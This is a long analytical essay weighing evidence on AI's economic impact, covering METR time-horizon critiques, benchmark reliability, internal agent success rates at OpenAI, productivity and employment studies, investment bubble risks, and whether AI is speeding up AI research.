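In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin says he thinks the graph's problems are bad enough that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace workers. He starts from the differences METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to grade every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. Nobody else is involved, so the agent never has to coordinate or compete. Resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the task, and almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

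METR scored its tasks for "messiness" based on 16 factors. No model in the 2025 study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. Those models are now well out of date, so the 30% figure doesn't show what current models can do, but his complaint about which result METR emphasized still seems fair.

Automatic marking has also been unreliable on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model passes if its code changes satisfy the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Epoch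 AI rated it "Flawed" in September. Faulty tests lower a model's score and familiar problems raise it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger for any particular model.

Code that passes a valid test may still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. This doesn't mean that half the work was worthless, since a human programmer might have fixed those faults after one round of comments, but someone still had to read the code.

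Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human timings. METR recruited engineers mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and he calculates that it had only about three successful timings per task in the main set. METR also paid these engineers by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Bonuses for finishing quickly would have offset this by an unknown amount. If the engineers took too long, METR's figures overstate the length of every task and the horizon of every model.

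That would be a serious error in the horizons but a much smaller one in the trend. If every timing is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Including failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so not every correction favours the skeptics. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would bias the trend, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

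Memorised answers could distort the trend as well. Witkin checked 35 families of tasks and found that the solutions were public for 11 and the tasks themselves were public for ten more. Newer models have usually trained on more of the internet, so they may have seen more of these tasks and solutions.

Marcus and Davis object to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. METR answers that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, which is true within METR's own set of tasks but plainly not across different kinds of task. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, for example, Marcus doubted that a model with a 16-hour horizon in software could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the related point that a higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another,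 but not of how many times better it is.

### What reliability costs

Marcus's strongest objection is to the 50% success rate. An employee who failed at half of their assignments would not keep the job for long, and he notes that there are no published figures for 95% or 99%.

A simple model gives an idea of what higher standards cost. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. This is LeCun's formula again, with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives

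chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

The longest task an agent can complete with probability p is therefore h × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

On these assumptions, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of 16 hours, or two days' work, would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 99% horizon will take about two years to reach 16 hours.

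Measured results are somewhat worse than the constant-risk model predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, where constant risk would have given 93. For Mythos Preview, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon at about four hours, much closer to the predicted five. But METR could put its 50% horizon only at 16 hours *or more*, so the true shortfall may be larger.

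The shortfall probably arises because agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing skill or a flaw in the task. These failures also make extrapolation risky. Extending a METR-style curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects the choice of curve more than the model's ability. If even 1% of the tasks are broken, no system can score above 99%.

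The value of a 50% success rate depends mainly on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking takes one hour, the person spends an average of five hours per job (one hour checking, plus eight hours of work on half of the jobs), which saves three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine, one hour more than without the agent. Even a 1% success rate could be extremely valuable in mathematics, where a program checks the proof, but it would be useless in a hospital.

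Marcus is right that the 50% horizon doesn't measure reliability. An unreliable model can still be useful, but people have to keep checking its work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Until recently, critics of the horizon had little data on how agents performed in real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's research staff. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge each task's outcome and estimate how long a person would have needed, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

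OpenAI published an update to *Research acceleration* on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. There were very large differences between kinds of work. The table below takes some of the update's figures directly from OpenAI and others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

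| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Two of the lowest figures here are for writing code, even though that is what these agents do best on public benchmarks. One plausible explanation is that a company's own systems are large, poorly documented and unlike anything in the training data. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

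On the day METR published its update, Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared these figures with METR's graph. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. He had already raised the OpenAI figure from the raw data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

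Naam then estimated what METR's measure would give for the same models, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Those estimates were 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. The original "AI 2027" scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

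A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports him on that last point, but it also shows something he gives less attention. If we treat each range of task lengths as its midpoint on a doubling scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
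| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon more than doubled, at about one doubling every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. Each curve depends on only two numbers, and the 80% values lie far outside the range those numbers cover, so their close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The contrast between the rows is more informative than any single figure.

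The difference between kinds of work could produce this contrast. If an agent always succeeded at three quarters of its tasks, however long they were, and always failed at the rest, its 50% horizon would be unlimited. But it would have no 80% horizon, because it would fail at a quarter of even the shortest tasks. Neither horizon would help a user identify which tasks it fails at. OpenAI's agents are much less consistent than this, but their success rates range from 25% to 79% across kinds of work, so an overall 80% horizon mostly reflects what they are worst at. That makes it a poor summary of what they can do, though it does show why they need supervision.

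There are other reasons not to take the 33-fold gap at face value:

- METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the problem. Naam himself reports that a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own staff would need, that could account for most of the gap.
- As agents improve, staff give them harder work. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and warned in November that its success rates reflect this as well as the quality of the models. If the tasks in each range of lengths became harder, the agents improved by more than the figures suggest.
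- Agents often succeed with a little help. In the six months before September, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. A measure of what agents do entirely alone leaves out the way most people use them.

Some biases probably run the other way. Researchers are unlikely to give an agent a task they are sure it will fail, so the average task in OpenAI's data may be easier for AI than a researcher's average task. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and outsiders can't check the classifier.

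Naam shows that people should not read METR's horizon as the amount of work they can safely hand over, but he hasn't shown that the trend is an illusion. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam includes this estimate among the charts he calls wrong. METR's own measurement, published that same day, was about a working week, so the extrapolation was a good forecast of METR's results.

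OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite their failures. In the company's November survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using them for three months. But people have been badly wrong before about how much AI helps them.

### What happens when programmers use AI

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

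The trial is better evidence about self-reports than about AI in general. Those developers knew their code so well that an assistant could tell them little, and the models were nearly two years older than today's. But the trial means that surveys in which programmers say AI saves them time deserve very little weight unless the time was measured.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the estimates suggested a speed-up. But by then many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted to use it on, which would tend to make the trial underestimate the benefit. METR considered the new results unreliable and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one alternative, analysing the transcripts of coding agents automatically. Nobody would have to give up AI for this,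 but the transcripts don't show what the programmer would have done without it.

METR has also tried measuring AI's contribution in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which AI would achieve more improvement than people for the same money.

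The results ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original. The test is demanding because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and it is closer to real research than most benchmarks because the agents had to find an improvement nobody had found before. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

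Studies of whole software projects compare what gets produced, so they don't have to ask anyone to work without AI. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more automated warnings, and both changes lasted. The researchers think this build-up of poor code helped to slow the projects down again.

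The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs in a product and find people who want it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a program written for one small firm may be very useful even if no one else downloads it. But a company that counted lines of code could conclude that its programmers had become nearly three times as productive, even though its customers might not notice any difference.

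## Whether the economy shows a transformation

Programmers who use AI write much more code than their customers notice, and AI may likewise affect the economy as a whole less than it affects individual tasks. The best-known skeptical estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024) that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

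### Acemoglu's sum

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by 0.2%.

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks within a decade and save about 14% on each. Multiplying 4.6% by the more exact figure of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%. GDP would rise a little more, because firms invest more when they become more productive. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP increase at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs had predicted 7%, according to MIT Sloan.

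Both inputs come from older studies. In 2023, researchers rated which tasks LLMs could speed up, and Acemoglu drew on their work for his estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks. A separate study of computer vision suggested that only 23% of computer-vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years. He applied that share to the 20% to get 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated the saving by averaging the results of two experiments. Customer-support agents became 14% more productive with an assistant based on GPT-3, and professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with an early version of ChatGPT. The average is 27%, and since labour makes up slightly more than half of costs, the total saving is 14.4%.

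All these studies concern systems from before 2024, and the one on computer vision isn't about language models at all. Larger inputs give larger gains:

| Share of tasks | Average saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 1.8% |

The second row shows the effect if firms find it worthwhile to use AI for every task on the 2023 list. The last shows the effect if AI halves the cost of 40% of everything people do. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, and only the last row comes close to doubling that rate. That row is also the least reliable, because the rule is accurate only for small changes. So Acemoglu's figure is probably too low for today's systems, but only very large inputs turn a modest effect into a transformation.

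Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% could be too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to measure, and he expects smaller gains where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of a good result. METR's finding that current models do much worse when a program can't score their work supports that expectation.

The main objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it covers only existing tasks, leaving out new tasks that AI might create and any speedup in science. His answer on new tasks, quoted by MIT, is "I don't think we know those yet". That is a fair reason to leave them out of a ten-year estimate, but it doesn't make their value zero. Faster science could matter more. If it added just 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the gain after ten years would be about 2%, three times his estimate.

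### How many firms use AI

The most representative figures on adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In November 2025, 17.3% of businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October 2026, the share was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much more common in large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees.

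Changes to the question make comparisons over longer periods difficult. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate for the largest firms rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% the following February. Much of that increase must come from the wording. In October 2026, after an executive order, the survey began calling the technology "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The share answering "yes" hardly changed and was 25.0% in the latest survey.

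In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies giving up AI. The chart was based on a fall of about two percentage points over one summer, and adoption has risen under every wording of the survey question since. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses extra Census questions from last winter, reports that firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. It had reached 21.8% by late July.

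Other surveys give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) takes its 86% from a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. In the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. Those surveys reached larger firms, or owners who had sought out business training, while the Census figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by how many people they employ, the 18% rises to 32%.

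All these figures count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. Most adopters in the Census data used AI in three or fewer business functions, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 18% of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Earnings, and the claim that 95% of pilots fail

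McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also covers profit. Only 37% of the 1,719 people surveyed in May and June said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its value significant was also unchanged, at about 6%. Over the same year, the share of large companies using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40%.

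Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. METR's trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be very wrong, but even real productivity gains may not show up in profits. Employees may use the time saved on something that earns nothing, or competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Some gains for one company are also losses for another. For example, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because AI tools let them build it themselves.

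Nearly three quarters of the 6% with the largest gains had redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the history of electric motors, but the top group has only 92 respondents, and well-run firms may be better at both reorganising and making money. McKinsey also advises companies on this kind of reorganisation.

A more famous figure came from a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a research group at MIT. *The GenAI Divide* said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which became "95% of corporate AI pilots fail" in many headlines. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed some 300 publicly announced projects. Their evidence can't support such an exact claim about companies in general.

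The headline also misdescribes the result, because it counts companies that never tried a tool as failed pilots. For AI tools built for a particular task, the report found that 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one to successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had reached a pilot and 40% had succeeded, or four in five of those that ran a pilot. The report also set a demanding standard for success, and its researchers were developing infrastructure for AI agents, which they recommended as the solution.

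Skeptics can make their case without the 95% figure. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey was much larger than the study behind the 95% figure, and its question was clear, but it ended before the most capable agents of 2026 were available. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about twice the gain Acemoglu expected over ten. The two measures of productivity may differ, and the executives are guessing about the future, but they seem more optimistic than he was.

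A later version of the survey may already show some of this. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian article that also promotes an AI course, says that the October revision covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. They reportedly said that AI had added about 0.2% a year to productivity growth over the past three years and had barely changed employment. If that is accurate, firms have already gained nearly as much as Acemoglu forecast for the decade, and the gain is still too small for most people to notice.

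### National productivity and the J-curve

American labour productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But one quarter proves little. The government had just revised the second quarter's rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter.

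National productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019, even though the share of businesses using AI rose by about two fifths. If AI had a large effect on national productivity, growth should have sped up.

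Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause this by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. But labour's share had been falling for many years before generative AI, so a new low is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a reason to expect disappointing productivity figures at first. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff, redesign procedures and build software. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts miss much of it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning the work. Its measured output falls to 95 units a day, so its productivity appears to fall by 5%. If the redesign later lets the firm make 110 units a day with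 all 100 employees, productivity appears to jump, because nobody counted the investment that made the gain possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computers and software, American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. So the effect can be large. The difficulty is that the early part of a J-curve looks just like a technology that doesn't work. Three kinds of evidence could help to distinguish them:

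- The hidden investment should be visible inside firms, as hours spent on training and redesign. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, three quarters of respondents outside the top group had not fundamentally redesigned their workflows. Most firms may therefore not have entered the dip yet, which is a different explanation from saying that the dip is hiding their gains.
- Firms that reorganised first should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. If those that redesigned their work in 2024 and 2025 are no more productive by the end of the decade, the J-curve will be a poor excuse.
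- The hidden investment has to be big enough. A steady amount of it lowers the measured level of productivity but not its growth. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it would have to increase by about 1% of output every year. After five years, American firms would be putting about $1.5 trillion a year into it, and someone would notice.

Because of the last point, the J-curve could not hide a transformation for long, though it could easily hide Acemoglu's 0.07% a year, or several times that.

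### Young workers

The strongest sign of AI in national data is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks an LLM could do or speed up.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show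 no comparable gap.

This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work, the employment of young workers has been flat or rising. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, though the classification of occupations comes from Anthropic's data about a single product.

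Critics suggested other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and hit hiring in some industries harder than in others (Fortune, 2026). Another explanation is remote work. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train, so employers may prefer experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

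| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Adjusting for education halves the estimated gap, and what remains could be zero. Something other than AI may have made employers less interested in graduates. But AI mostly does the kind of work that graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

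Exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites other American and British studies that found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, but that decline began in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

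The best-known contrary evidence is from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users and found no effect on pay or hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1%.

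The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop in 2024, while the American gap kept growing until mid-2026. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly followed people who had jobs, whereas the American change is in who gets hired. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so they could fare very badly with little effect on the average.

Employers have so far overestimated AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of this year's respondents said it had. Now 39% expect it to happen in the next year. The earlier overestimate is a reason to doubt that forecast, though if AI is mostly reducing the hiring of beginners, some managers may not describe this as a cut.

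### Whether the boom is a bubble

Some skeptics look at investment instead. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count in Tom's Hardware, up 77% from the year before. The companies that sell the leading models earn far less. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and in September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion.

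A data centre earns money for several years, so $725 billion should not be compared directly with $135 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, one year's spending works out to $145 billion for each year of use, before electricity, staff or profit. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would not quite cover that, and more spending follows each year. But the four big companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and other cloud customers. If the report is right, OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled since the end of 2025, so it is growing faster than the investment. Whether the spending pays off depends mostly on how long that continues.

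Customers' budgets may be one limit on AI use. A fifth of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs had restricted their organisation's use of AI, although 60% expected their organisation to invest more next year. Even if every customer were American, revenue of $135 billion would be about 0.4% of US GDP. Paid AI is still a small part of the economy, though users may get much more value than they pay for.

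Circular financing makes some of the industry's revenue harder to interpret. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centres full of Nvidia's chips. If a chipmaker gives a customer $10 billion and the customer spends it all on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no one outside the two companies has paid for AI. Such deals can be legal and sensible, since the chipmaker receives shares in return. But they make sales a poorer measure of demand, and if the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a buyer. Subscriptions and fees paid by ordinary businesses are better evidence that people want the product.

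A crash would show that investors had paid too much or expected profits too early, not that AI was useless. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing, and later companies used the cables that bankrupt ones had laid. Investors can also lose money on a technology that works well if competition forces prices down and customers keep most of the benefit.

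A crash could still slow AI down. Developers depend on enormous spending to train and run their models, and AI chips lose their value much faster than railway lines or buried cables. Forecasts that assume ever larger data centres would then be wrong about dates, even if right about what the technology can do. If customers who had used AI for years gave it up when they had to pay its full cost, that would be better evidence against the technology itself than a crash.

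## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies' customers may take decades to reorganise their work, but the companies' own research could change much faster. If AI systems did most of that research, each generation could produce the next one sooner. Superintelligence might then arrive within a few years, while most offices and hospitals still looked much as they do now. A skeptic could therefore read all the economic data correctly and still be badly wrong about the next decade. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor now make an exception for recursive self-improvement.

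People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says it doesn't have. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, uses "weak recursion" in *Iron Makes Iron* for the milder case in which a technology is a key input into its own production. AI has clearly reached that stage, since programmers at every leading AI company now use it to build the next models. The dispute is about how much AI speeds up its own development.

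### When a loop runs away

Researchers often describe the strength of the loop with a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency doubles when a company can get the same performance from half the computing power. The easiest discoveries usually come first, so each further doubling of efficiency tends to take more work.

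Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did. To double efficiency, the total amount of research has to grow by 41% if r is 2, by 100% if r is 1 and by 300% if r is 0.5. Putting the two effects together, each doubling takes

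2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. The first three rows of this table show the result if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| r = 2, experiments limited by chips | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
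| r = 1, experiments limited by chips | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would add up to only 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but AI could improve enormously before then. With r at 0.5, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, even though machines do all the work, so fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause an explosion.

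The last two rows account for researchers' need for chips to run experiments. If a company has a fixed number of chips, twice as many AI researchers get half as many experiments each. If doubling the researchers therefore speeds up research by only 41%, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/r − 1/2, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. A company can loosen this limit by buying more chips, but its progress then depends partly on how fast it can buy them.

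These examples assume that AI does all the research, whereas today it does only part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general method that covers both cases. It estimates an elasticity for each link in a feedback loop, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities to get the loop's strength. For example, if making AI 1% better raised research effort by 0.4%, and 1% more research effort made AI 1.5% better, the loop's strength would be 0.6. A loop sustains its own acceleration only if its strength is above 1. The paper's rough calculation from existing data is that the loops are not yet that strong but seem to be getting stronger. Ramez Naam reached a more skeptical conclusion in September in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the loop would have to be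 five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its strength at only 0.1 to 0.2.

A feedback loop can speed up research substantially without running away. At a strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In the long run, such a loop would double the pace of progress and keep it there. Under Naam's figures, the pace would rise by only 11% to 25%. If AI has already made research nearly twice as fast at any company, his estimate is probably too low for that company, but the loop there could still be far from running away.

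### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that this has happened comes from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

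METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

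METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's current share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

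People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

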